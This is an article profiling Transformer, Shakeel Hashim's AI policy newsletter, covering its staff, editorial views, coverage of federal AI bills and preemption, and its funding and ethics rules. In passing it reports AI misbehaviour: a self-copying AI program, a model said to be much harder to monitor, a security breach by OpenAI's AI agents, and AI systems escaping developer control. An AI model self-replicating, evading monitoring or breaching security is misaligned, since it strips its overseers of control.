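# Transformer, the AI policy and safety publication edited by Shakeel Hashim

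## What Transformer is and how it grew

Transformer is an online publication about the politics, industry and risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Shakeel Hashim, a London-based journalist, launched it in May 2024 and still edits it. It is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and pays reporters to cover AI. It is free to read and, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), carries no advertising or sponsorship. Every Friday subscribers receive Transformer Weekly, an email that opens with a commentary on the biggest story and sums up the week in AI. The site also runs reported features, analysis and opinion pieces by outside experts. The publication shares its name with the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals.

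Transformer is written for people with some say over what happens with AI. On its About page, the staff call them "decision makers"; in 2024 Hashim described them as policymakers and people interested in AI policy. The weekly briefing's writers assume a good deal of knowledge. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the 4 December briefing, discusses the powers a bill would give CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, without explaining the initials.

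Almost everything on record about Transformer's history comes from Transformer itself, in a launch post, a relaunch post, the About page and a series of job advertisements. These documents are promotional, and some of what Hashim wrote in them can't be checked. Other parts can be compared with the bylines in the archive and a few notices by outsiders, which mostly agree with Transformer's account.

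### From private email to public newsletter

In Transformer's launch post, Hashim wrote that for the past year he had sent a private weekly email summarizing AI news to hundreds of people who worked in the field, including some very powerful ones in government, academia and nonprofits. He didn't name any of them, so the claim rests on his word. By his dates, he started the email around the spring of 2023, less than a year after he left journalism.

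His earlier career explains a lot about what Transformer became. His profile on an online forum, *Shakeel Hashim*, lists jobs as a journalist at Finimize, a financial news service, journalist and growth manager at Protocol, and news editor at The Economist. A short biography from Giving What We Can, also titled *Shakeel Hashim*, describes Protocol as a technology news site from the publisher of Politico. Two of his later colleagues at Transformer also worked at Protocol.

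In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism hired him as its head of communications. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then do it. Some give to global health charities, and others work on AI safety, which aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In Transformer's first public issue, Hashim quoted a list of dangers from an interim scientific report by a large international panel. The list included AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and society losing control over AI systems. The panel added that researchers disagree about how likely these dangers are.

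Hashim's job at the Centre was nearly the opposite of reporting. The Centre's staff wrote in *Some updates in EA communications* (2022) that he would speak for the whole movement, not just his employer. He would seek coverage in credible media, advise the movement's spokespeople on dealing with journalists, and fill what they saw as a gap in press strategy. People from several organisations, including Open Philanthropy, were already meeting regularly to discuss press coverage. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is now Transformer's main funder. Hashim also advised several AI safety organisations on communications.

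Tarbell gave Hashim a way back into journalism. In 2024, Tarbell said its journalists-in-residence scheme funded senior writers to pursue longer investigations, try entrepreneurial projects and learn about AI. Hashim was one of the first two writers the scheme supported, and he credited that support with making Transformer free to read.

In the Transformer launch post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated", a trait he said it shared with The Economist, and wrote that he did not believe in hiding his opinions for the sake of objectivity. He also listed his conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of AI safety work and advocacy, partly funded his residency. He had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised the AI safety groups he would now be covering. He said that neither Open Philanthropy nor Tarbell had any control over what he wrote, "but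 the potential for bias is there". Readers can see from this list where a slant might come from, though they would still have to read the articles to find out whether there is one.

Hashim explained most fully why he saw a need for another AI newsletter in an interview with Filan (2025), in *38.4*, an episode of a podcast on AI research. He said that newsletters from media companies tended to promote those companies' own articles, while independent ones often covered a single area, such as fundraising deals or policy. He wanted one place that covered everything and took very little time to read, with about a sentence for each item and a link for anyone who wanted more. The first public issue broadly fits that description, with a very long list of short bullet points on subjects ranging from a Senate group's plan for AI policy to Meta's interest in earphones with cameras.

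His other aim was to write down arguments that people in AI made to each other but had never published in a short and readable form. His example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought many people had good reasons for supporting these rules, but hardly anyone had explained them simply.

For about its first year, Transformer was almost entirely Hashim's work. The archive page Transformer's *Weekly Briefing* lists twelve issues between early October 2024 and mid-January 2025, and Hashim signed every one. It lists no issue for the last Friday of October and none between 6 December and 3 January, but such gaps are to be expected in a one-person newsletter. When he spoke to Filan, Hashim was also running Tarbell's new grants programme, so he presumably spent less than a full working week on Transformer.

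### The relaunch and the staff

Transformer's plan to expand became public in April 2025. Roush (2025), in *Transformer seeks a managing editor*, posted the advertisement on a site about business journalism. The new editor would help run the newsroom, commission staff and freelancers, and earn between $100,000 and $145,000. That month Transformer also advertised for a reporter, at $65,000 to $90,000, a post Hashim described as suitable for someone with no experience of journalism. He wanted both recruits to be enthusiastic about journalism that took the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

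Transformer was publishing writers other than Hashim before the new team arrived. Its *Analysis* archive page shows two articles from August 2025 by outside writers, Marty Swant on accounts of "AI psychosis" and James Ball on a copyright case against Anthropic. The relaunch the next month, which Hashim called "Transformer 2.0", was therefore less abrupt than the name suggests. In his announcement on Transformer, he described the old version as "(mostly) one-person", which is about right.

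Three people joined Hashim. Jasper Jackson, who had worked at the Guardian, the New Statesman and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, became managing editor. Celia Ford became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. The job had been advertised as entry-level, but she had a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked at Vox and Wired. Jamie Condliffe, formerly of the New York Times and Protocol, took charge of a new section for opinion pieces by outside contributors, which opened the following day with an article by Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar. Hashim kept the weekly briefing and promised many more reported features. He told readers that by default they would get the briefing and one other email a week, or two when there was a lot of news.

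Transformer next sought a reporter to cover the White House, Congress, the important states and the industry's lobbying. Its advertisement, *We're hiring a policy reporter*, closed in December 2025. The reporter would break news and sometimes write the lead item of the weekly briefing, which had until then been Hashim's platform. Roush (2026) announced Veronica Irwin's appointment on 3 February in *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*, noting that she had spent most of the previous seven years freelancing, partly on cryptocurrency regulation. This is one of the few steps in the publication's growth that an outsider reported at the time.

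In April 2026, Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience* advertised for the publication's first employee who would not write or edit articles. The role involved finding new readers, running Transformer's social media accounts and managing its paid campaigns on LinkedIn. Transformer hired Oliver Kemp, who had been audience editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

The headcounts in these advertisements leave out Condliffe, who was editing the opinion section throughout. The late 2025 advertisement gives a newsroom of three, which matches Hashim, Jackson and Ford, and the April 2026 one gives a newsroom of four, which adds Irwin. Condliffe may work part-time or on contract, but neither advertisement explains the omission.

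As of late 2026, Transformer's About page lists six people: Hashim as editor, Jackson as managing editor, Irwin as senior policy reporter, Ford as reporter, Condliffe as opinion editor and Kemp as head of audience. Four work in Britain, although much of the coverage concerns Washington. Irwin divides her time between Washington and New York, and Ford lives in Oakland. Hashim, Irwin and Condliffe all worked at Protocol, and Jackson and Kemp both worked at the Bureau.

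The bylines match the list. Irwin (2026) alone signed the 4 September briefing, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. A solo byline for Irwin would have been hard to imagine two years earlier. The December briefing, by Hashim and two colleagues, points readers to a series on the 2028 presidential election with pieces by Jackson, freelance reporters and two members of Congress. The newsletter can now appear without Hashim writing it, but he still leads the newsroom and sets its strategy, and he wrote the lead item in the December briefing.

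### What the publication stands for

Transformer's About page and ethics guide use nearly the same words to set out the staff's shared beliefs about transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to reshape society radically. The staff believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society might be close to developing it, and a chance that it could bring risks on the scale of whole societies. They don't claim to know how likely either is or when it might happen, but they think the odds over the coming decades are high enough to take seriously. Beyond these beliefs, they are free to disagree with one another, including in print. Their stated purpose is to give decision-makers what they need to "anticipate and steer" the effects of transformative AI.

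Hashim told Filan that transformative AI is a system that can do all, or very nearly all, of what a human can do. Transformer's published statement of beliefs instead defines it by its effect on society. That definition is broader, because AI that excelled at a few jobs might upend an economy while still failing at many things people find easy. It lets Transformer cover such a case without anyone having to settle whether machines have matched human ability.

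The tone has also changed. In the 2024 launch post, Hashim wrote as "I", called AI "a very big deal", said "we need to regulate it", and described the newsletter as focused on AI safety. The 2025 statement uses "we" and drops both the call for regulation and the phrase "AI safety". It keeps only a heavily hedged belief that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society *might* be on the cusp. The relaunch announcement on Transformer is slightly bolder and omits "non-negligible chance". In it, Hashim wrote that he had launched Transformer with the simple mission of helping decision-makers to anticipate and steer transformative AI, but the launch post contains neither that mission nor the term "transformative AI". It offered a fast, complete digest with a point of view.

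The new wording very probably dates from September 2025, since the relaunch post has most of the same sentences. The date is slightly uncertain because Transformer's ethics guide gives 8 September 2025 as its last update but includes contact details for Irwin, who joined in 2026, so someone edited the guide later without changing the date.

Hashim gave no reason for the softer language, but the most likely one is practical. One person can declare that AI needs regulating, but a newsroom whose members disagree can't easily endorse that view, and a reporter who needs sources in both parties in Congress may prefer to keep it off the About page. There is little sign that Hashim has changed his own mind. In the December 2026 briefing by Hashim and colleagues, his lead item welcomed three bills to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, as "an immensely positive sign". He complained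 that most of the strongest bill would take 18 months to come into force, "a very, very long wait" given the speed of progress. His impatience suggests that he expects transformative AI soon, rather than at some point in the coming decades.

The creed is best read as a minimum that everyone on the staff can accept, and Hashim's own position goes well beyond it. Transformer's job advertisement *We're hiring a policy reporter* asked for candidates "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views". Most people who work in AI could meet that requirement, but many journalists might not. Hashim told Filan that most of the profession did not believe in transformative AI, and that many reporters dismissed talk of its arrival as marketing. He thought their scepticism was justified, given how often technologists had promised to change the world and failed. But he wanted reporters to treat the claim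 as a serious hypothetical and ask what would follow for the economy, politics or the risk of catastrophe if the companies turned out to be right.

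## What Transformer publishes and what it argues

Hashim's opinions are easiest to find in the Friday email, which also carries a lot of straight news. The briefing of 4 December 2026, by Hashim and colleagues, opens with three bullet points headed "Need to know". Members of Congress had attacked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at several hearings. The National Security Agency wanted "immediate" work on cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

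Next, in "The big story", Hashim compared the three frontier AI bills in about 400 words. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim preferred the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, which would put government testers inside AI companies. The other two bills leave testing to independent organisations. SAFE would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, which Hashim read as a power to ban AI research done entirely by AI systems.

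The comparison would save a congressional aide an afternoon of work, but it is one-sided. Hashim complains only that the bills would do too little or start too late, and he quotes nobody who thinks they would do too much.

A second signed item, under "Also notable", covers Huang's week in Washington, where politicians questioned him about Nvidia chips reaching China. Hashim called Huang's Senate performance "abysmal", then told readers what to expect next, including the commerce secretary's appearance before a Senate committee on 17 December. Links to the week's Transformer articles follow, then "The discourse", a collection of quotations from public debate. That week it began with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, calling for standards to keep people in control of the future.

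A June 2026 issue, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, shows the rest of the format. "Policy" has about thirty short entries. "Influence" covers lobbying and election money, "Industry" goes company by company, and "Moves" lists job changes. Research, recommended reading and a meme follow. Few entries are longer than a couple of sentences. One covers work by Mert Demirer of MIT and others, who found that programmers using AI tools created or edited three times as many files, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Another is about a property tax exemption that Grimes County had given SpaceX for a chip factory. An October 2025 issue, Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, has the same parts in the same order. "Also notable" is the only part of the December email missing from both older issues.

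Nearly all of these entries summarise other outlets' reporting, frequently using the word "reportedly". The writers show their opinions in their phrasing. In June they said David Sacks, who had led attempts to stop an executive order on AI testing, "tried to spin this one as a win". They called a self-copying AI program built by University of Toronto researchers "terrifying". They also quote opponents in "The discourse", though they don't always include the opponents' reasons. In October 2025 they quoted Sacks accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, saying that many AI safety organisations "lack epistemic humility".

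### The argument over preemption

Hashim returned to the question of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, at least three times in fourteen months, with a different deal under discussion each time. Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry wanted preemption. People worried about severe harm from AI faced an awkward tradeoff, because a federal safety law could cover the whole country at once, but a weak one might stop the states from doing better.

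In October 2025, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, were urging safety advocates to move quickly to accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. As Hashim summarized their case, the advocates should do this even if it meant abandoning the rest of the coalition that had formed against the industry, because their position would weaken with time. Leicht expected concern about children and jobs to drown out frontier safety as more voters started paying attention to AI. The industry was also funding super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

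Hashim called this "a terrible idea". He thought the money was less frightening than it looked, because there was little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the new AI super PACs, had swung elections. He also doubted that there were enough votes. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws had failed to find even 50 senators, and a future attempt would probably need 60. Democrats would demand exceptions for subjects such as child safety, and each exception would lose Republican votes. Finally, he argued that safety advocates who dropped their partners would struggle to find partners again.

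The point about partners is the best in the piece. Hashim agreed with Leicht that frontier safety would probably slip down the agenda, but drew the opposite conclusion, that a group about to lose the public's attention needs allies more than ever. His alternative was weaker. He wanted advocates to offer preemption on frontier safety alone in return for transparency rules, a formal legal footing for CAISI and perhaps a testing regime. He said this could pass, but he gave no reason why Republicans who wanted broad preemption would settle for so little, and his own arithmetic about exceptions counts against it.

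Eight months later, in Transformer's June briefing, Hashim called the Great American AI Act the best and most serious AI safety bill yet. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year. It would also require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would check whether a company was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. As Hashim understood the draft, companies could ignore the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told him that the version the two lawmakers meant to introduce would make companies follow it.

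The trade-off was a three-year override of state laws on the "development" of AI models, though states could still regulate their "deployment". On paper this was close to the narrow deal Hashim had asked for. But the line between development and deployment was unclear, and he warned that the clause might override some child-safety bills without adequately replacing them. States would also lose the power to tighten their frontier safety rules, leaving that to Congress, which had so far produced no such rules.

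Hashim was gentler with Leicht this time. He set out Leicht's argument that the bill would start building the federal machinery needed to govern AI, and added that waiting for a Democratic Congress could prove "very expensive" given how urgent the problem was. He didn't say whether advocates should take the deal, and had little need to, because House Democrats were signalling strong opposition, the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical, and many AI safety groups had come out against it. The bargain was fairly narrow, but it had proved nearly as hard to sell as the broad one he had dismissed.

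By December the terms had changed again, and none of the three new bills would override stronger state laws. In a bracketed aside, Hashim called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". As recently as September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws. In early October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* fears among Democrats that Republicans would force through their preferred bill between the November elections and the new Congress.

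Hashim didn't explain what had changed, but the elections were probably a major cause. Democrats take over Congress in January, so they have little reason to concede preemption in December. The leaders of the big AI companies had also spent September calling for a slowdown and federal legislation, which made it harder to argue that any strong bill was an attack on the industry.

Hashim's 2025 advice has held up fairly well. He said that safety advocates were in a stronger position than they thought, and the current bills would require them to give up much less than Ball and Leicht proposed. But none of the bills has passed. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version, and SAFE has only one Republican backer, so dropping preemption may have lost votes that a law would need. Fourteen months have also passed, and in June Hashim had begun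 to worry about the drawbacks of waiting.

In all three pieces he treated preemption as a concession and asked what safety advocates would get in return. He wrote as their ally, and in October 2025 he told them to "show some backbone". Readers of that issue got Ball and Leicht's case only through his rebuttal, but he gave their reasons, so a careful reader can still work out where his argument is weak.

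### Reporting, and a poll

Outsiders can check Transformer's reporting most easily when it covers election money. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) used the latest Federal Election Commission filings to follow Leading the Future, the industry's best-known super PAC. The group had launched the year before with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Brockman, but it reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Building the Future, its new super PAC for supporting data centres, also reported none, although it had just spent $400,000 backing Darline Graham in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin inferred from this mismatch that the money had arrived after 30 September, when the reporting period ended.

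They described Leading the Future as in "dire straits", which goes further than that number supports. The zero shows only that donors had stopped giving for three months, and a committee that started with over $100 million could go a quarter without donations and still have plenty left. They also recalled in the lead that the group once looked as if it would "bulldoze through the midterms". But in October 2025, two months after he first wrote about the group, Hashim was telling safety advocates that the threat from it was overstated.

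Ford reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster. OpenAI released the model on the evening of 3 September 2026, and Irwin's briefing the next day cited Ford's report that it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". Irwin used the story to make a political point, since the Senate was on its summer recess for another ten days. In June, Irwin had profiled Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate with an unusually detailed AI agenda.

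At the start of December 2026, Transformer published *2028: The AI Election*, a collection of seven pieces with its own website. Hashim wrote the opening essay, on why it would be risky for candidates to ignore AI. Irwin wrote about campaign money, which she expected to far exceed spending in the midterms, and the freelance reporter Issie Lapowsky covered the groups trying to shape the Democrats' policy.

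*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) is a guide to eight likely candidates for 2028, three Republicans and five Democrats. Its entry on Vice President JD Vance relies on his public record. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned European leaders against burdensome AI rules. When AI executives began asking for regulation in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", and he suspected large companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller ones. Stokel-Walker also reports Vance's belief that AI will never replace human beings. Links let readers check the quotations. Vance's motives are harder to establish, and Stokel-Walker sensibly uses "seems" when describing them. The guide is a useful record of what the politicians have said so far, but their positions could change before 2028.

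The series also includes Jackson's report on a poll, apparently by PF Global, under the headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The finding supports Hashim's essay so closely that it needs an outside comparison. That autumn, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The pollster's own account, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

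Those results make Transformer's headline believable but don't confirm it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still not want a president to slow it down, especially if the question mentions China. Poll results on a "slowdown" depend heavily on how the pollster defines the word and which alternatives the poll offers.

Even a well-worded question would not show that people will vote on the issue. Stokel-Walker cited a better indication, a Reuters/Ipsos poll from election day in which 42% of registered voters called limiting data centre construction very important or their most important issue. But people also object to data centres for local reasons, and someone who opposes one nearby need not support a national slowdown. AP-NORC also found little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune, so it's unclear who would benefit if people did vote on it.

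Hashim often relies on polls. In 2025 he told safety advocates to hold out, partly because voters wanted AI regulated. In September 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a survey in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Hashim argued in the piece that President Trump's hostility to regulation was bad policy and would hurt him politically. The survey is good evidence that people are worried, but weaker evidence that the worry will decide an election, since people can hold alarming beliefs about AI and still choose a president based on the cost of living.

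### Outside opinion

Condliffe pointedly chose Rumman Chowdhury as one of the opinion section's first two writers. Chowdhury, who used to run Twitter's AI ethics team, does not share the safety movement's outlook. Her article shows that Transformer will publish a critic but not how often, and an editor has the most reason to advertise a broad range of views when opening a new section.

Only a count of every opinion piece would settle that, and the briefing would need a similar count of its issues. All seven issues discussed here lead on American politics, but several were chosen because they deal with federal AI bills, and four come from the two months before the midterms, so they can't show how much attention Transformer gives to research, Europe or the labour market over a whole year.

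The three outside pieces in the October 2025 issue give some idea of the mix in an ordinary week. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl explained why fast progress had forced an early update to their International AI Safety Report. Ben Stewart argued for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, to make it harder to build biological weapons with AI's help. James Ball considered what would happen after an AI crash. The first two are safety arguments by people who plainly accept that AI poses serious risks, while Ball's piece covers a subject that a newsroom preoccupied with transformative AI could easily neglect.

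The 2028 series is balanced between the parties. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move quickly, and Trahan argued that Democrats shouldn't wait until 2028 to act. Both assumed that AI needs some safeguards. Trahan's article appeared in the same week that Hashim reviewed her bill, and her aide had been a source for his June commentary. These ties are close, though such ties are common in specialist political journalism, and Hashim still ranked a rival bill above hers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's draft, using the FRONTIER Act as the standard the company had failed to meet.

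Transformer also uses opinion pieces to make contentious arguments that its reporters might prefer to avoid. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in February, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused the left of treating AI as something "to hate, to mock, and to ignore" while the right thought about humanity's long-term future. The essay opens with a similar complaint from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. A few politicians can't refute a claim about a whole movement, including its magazines and intellectuals, but the claim soon became outdated as a description of the left in Congress. By June the briefing was listing Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund holding stock in AI companies, Elizabeth Warren's data centre tax and Greg Casar's tax on AI use, and in September Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

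## Who pays for Transformer and how independent it is

Transformer's donors share the worries about AI that run through its coverage. That doesn't prove their money shaped the coverage, since Hashim worked in effective altruism before he ran the newsletter, and donors tend to back people they already agree with. But Transformer is free to read and carries no advertising, so it would struggle to survive if its donors stopped giving.

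### Where the money comes from

Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder and says its publisher, the Tarbell Center, has a range of other funders. Tarbell is a US charity that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022 and still runs. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in the AI safety grant database Trace, lists 17 grants to Tarbell totaling $25,993,457 since 2022. It is the fullest public account of Tarbell's income.

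| Funder | Number of grants | Total given | Share of all money listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 3 | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects | 1 | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple | 1 | about $10,500 | under 0.1% |
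| Six donors through Manifund's website | 6 | $28,650 | 0.1% |

In September 2026, the Tarbell Center returned all of the $28,650 shown in the last row because Manifund, which runs both the fundraising site and the database, had hired Caroline Ellison. She had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, once a large source of money for effective altruism. Trace still includes the refunded donations.

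Trace also misses some donors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists seven funders that aren't in Trace, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but gives no amounts. Transformer has disclosed that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave money to Tarbell, and Longview is on neither list. So 89% is Coefficient's share of only the grants that Manifund found. Still, the missing donors would have had to give more than $20 million in total to bring Coefficient's share of all the funding below half.

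Coefficient's own records confirm only a little of this. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, described a $575,000 grant to Training for Good, another organisation Crosson had co-founded, for the Tarbell Fellowship and Training for Good's general costs. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which copies a later version of the record, lists the grant as $999,000 after an update in February 2025. That is about 4% of the sum Trace attributes to Coefficient, and some of it may have paid for things other than the fellowship.

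Open Philanthropy placed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people" working to reduce global catastrophic risks. That is a movement-building purpose, and a newsroom might be uncomfortable with it. But the grant predates Transformer, and Coefficient may have had other reasons for its later grants.

All these sums are Tarbell's, and there seems to be no public budget for Transformer alone. In 2025 Tarbell sought an extra $6.4 million for all its programmes, including a five-person Transformer, but didn't say how much Transformer would get. The best clue to Transformer's costs is the pay in its job advertisements. In April 2026 it advertised for a head of audience at £62,000 to £78,000 in Britain, or $92,000 to $128,000 in the United States. This and earlier advertisements suggest that six people cost between half a million and a million dollars a year, before benefits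 and freelancers' fees.

Tarbell has tried to find other donors, but its appeal through Manifund raised very little. One donor, Marcus Abramovitch, objected to the attempt, writing that he was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy, because charities would end up competing for the same small donors. That may make sense for a research group, but a news organisation has a particular reason to want many donors, because it can then risk offending any one of them. Tarbell would lose $28,650 if it broke with Manifund over a matter of principle, but it could hardly break with Coefficient.

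Tarbell also pays for a lot of journalism outside Transformer. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, its one-year fellowship consists of three months of training and nine months in a newsroom. It has also paid for senior writers' residencies, including Hashim's. In June, Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* that Tarbell offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual reporting projects. Creative Writing News lists Hashim on the "independent panel" that assesses applications for these grants, although he is one of Tarbell's leaders.

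In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms, new media ventures and series by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants were $250,000 for an investigative team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. A year earlier, Tarbell had planned only a $500,000 pilot. It presumably raised a lot of money in between, most likely from Coefficient.

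### The written rules

Transformer has a fairly strict ethics guide. Funders take no part in choosing stories and do not review articles or influence their content, conclusions or framing. The staff promise to disclose the relationship if they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one.

The first rule would stop a donor from killing a story, but no written rule could stop an editor from knowing which donor could close the publication. Nothing on record shows that Hashim has softened a story for Coefficient, but outsiders would rarely find out about one he decided not to commission.

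An easier gap to fix is that the disclosure rule covers Transformer's funders but not the many other AI safety organisations they fund. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents. Transformer could quote a Redwood researcher criticising OpenAI without telling readers that the researcher and the reporter share a funder. Disclosing this in every article would be tedious, but Transformer could easily publish a standing list of the organisations that share its funders.

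The guide also says that Transformer is independent of Tarbell and that its staff do not speak for the publisher, its fellows or other journalists it funds. But Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team, according to Transformer's About page, so he helps run the publisher and has reason to care about its reputation and fundraising. His role there probably protects Transformer from interference by Tarbell, but it offers less protection if Transformer needs to report on Tarbell itself. The guide mentions no outside board or ombudsman, and it directs readers with complaints to Hashim.

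The guide says Transformer never accepts payment from companies to write about them and runs no paid opinion pieces. Company employees may write opinion pieces if the article gives their affiliation. Transformer "currently" takes no advertising or sponsorship, though the wording suggests this could change. Having no advertisers spares the staff any pressure from them but makes Transformer more dependent on donors.

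Transformer's staff may not accept gifts worth more than about $50, and they pay their own way to corporate events. They can't own or bet on shares in companies they cover, or own funds that specialise in AI, but they may own broad index funds. A reporter with a significant conflict of interest involving an AI company, such as a spouse who works there, can't cover that company directly but may write about its competitors or the wider industry with a disclosure.

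The guide counts only romantic and financial relationships as conflicts, and says outright that Transformer will not disclose friendships. Most newsrooms would find it impractical to list every friendship, but AI safety is a small field where people move between charities, companies and government, share offices and attend the same conferences. Friendship and old loyalties may well influence a reporter more than owning a few shares would. The guide doesn't mention former employers either. Hashim listed his past work for AI safety groups when he launched Transformer, but no rule requires him to repeat this in an article about one of them.

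Freelancers follow looser rules. They can own AI shares but must tell their editor about any potential conflict, and the editor decides whether to disclose it to readers. This matters more as Transformer grows, because freelancers wrote part of its series on the 2028 election.

The remaining rules concern accuracy. Editors mark corrections and updates, except for typos, and repeat significant newsletter corrections in a later edition. Reporters must put critical claims to the person or company concerned before publishing them. Staff use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, and promise to check the results as carefully as everything else. They don't promise to tell readers which articles AI helped draft.

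### Two articles about Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test of these rules because Transformer's funders have been close to it from the start. In 2021 the company announced that Tallinn had led its first big funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

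It is harder to establish how large a financial stake Tallinn and Moskovitz have in Anthropic today. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) wrote that he suspected both were "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning the industry as a whole. He also noted that Anthropic had recently gone public, which makes it easier for early investors to sell their shares.

Tarbell takes no corporate donations from organisations that develop or deploy frontier AI, and it does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. This policy doesn't rule out donations from an early Anthropic investor who doesn't work there. It also doesn't seem to rule out an Anthropic employee's donation to a Coefficient fund that later supported Tarbell.

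Transformer's March 2026 feature *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* covered a similar possibility. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The reporter calculated that at the company's $380 billion valuation, their pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. Much of this money could go to nonprofits that check the safety of Anthropic's models.

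The feature is fairly critical of Transformer's own circle. It warns of "group think" among AI safety organisations whose staff see the world much as Anthropic's do, and quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, accusing Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A newsroom determined to please Coefficient would have left out her accusation. The reporter softened the criticism a little by praising Coefficient for admitting that its share of AI safety funding was too large.

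The feature's disclosures are thorough but were incomplete at first. It identifies Coefficient as Transformer's primary funder and Kaufman, whom the reporter interviewed, as a donor to Tarbell. A footnote quotes Tarbell's policy on money from AI companies. The original article left out Longview, another likely destination for Anthropic money, and the editors added it in an update dated 12 March. They followed their corrections rule, but the omission suggests that reporters may not have a complete list of funders to check.

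The feature doesn't mention that Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, the company whose shares it is about. It does mention Moskovitz's wealth, his role at Coefficient, and a gift of roughly $10,500 from Kaufman and his wife, but the investments are much more relevant than the gift. Transformer followed its disclosure rule as written, which covers its own relationship with a funder but not the funder's relationship with the company in the story. Readers of an article about where Anthropic's wealth will go would want to know both.

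Seven months later, Hashim attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico had published. He had three main objections:

- The outside evaluators who check AI companies could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audits.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider the harm a ban might do to the developer, to users and to the public, but not the harm the model might do.
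- State legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risks.

Hashim wrote that the draft read like Anthropic's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". He credited the company with good provisions on security and on AI systems that escape their developers' control, and reported that it had promised to revise the language on preemption.
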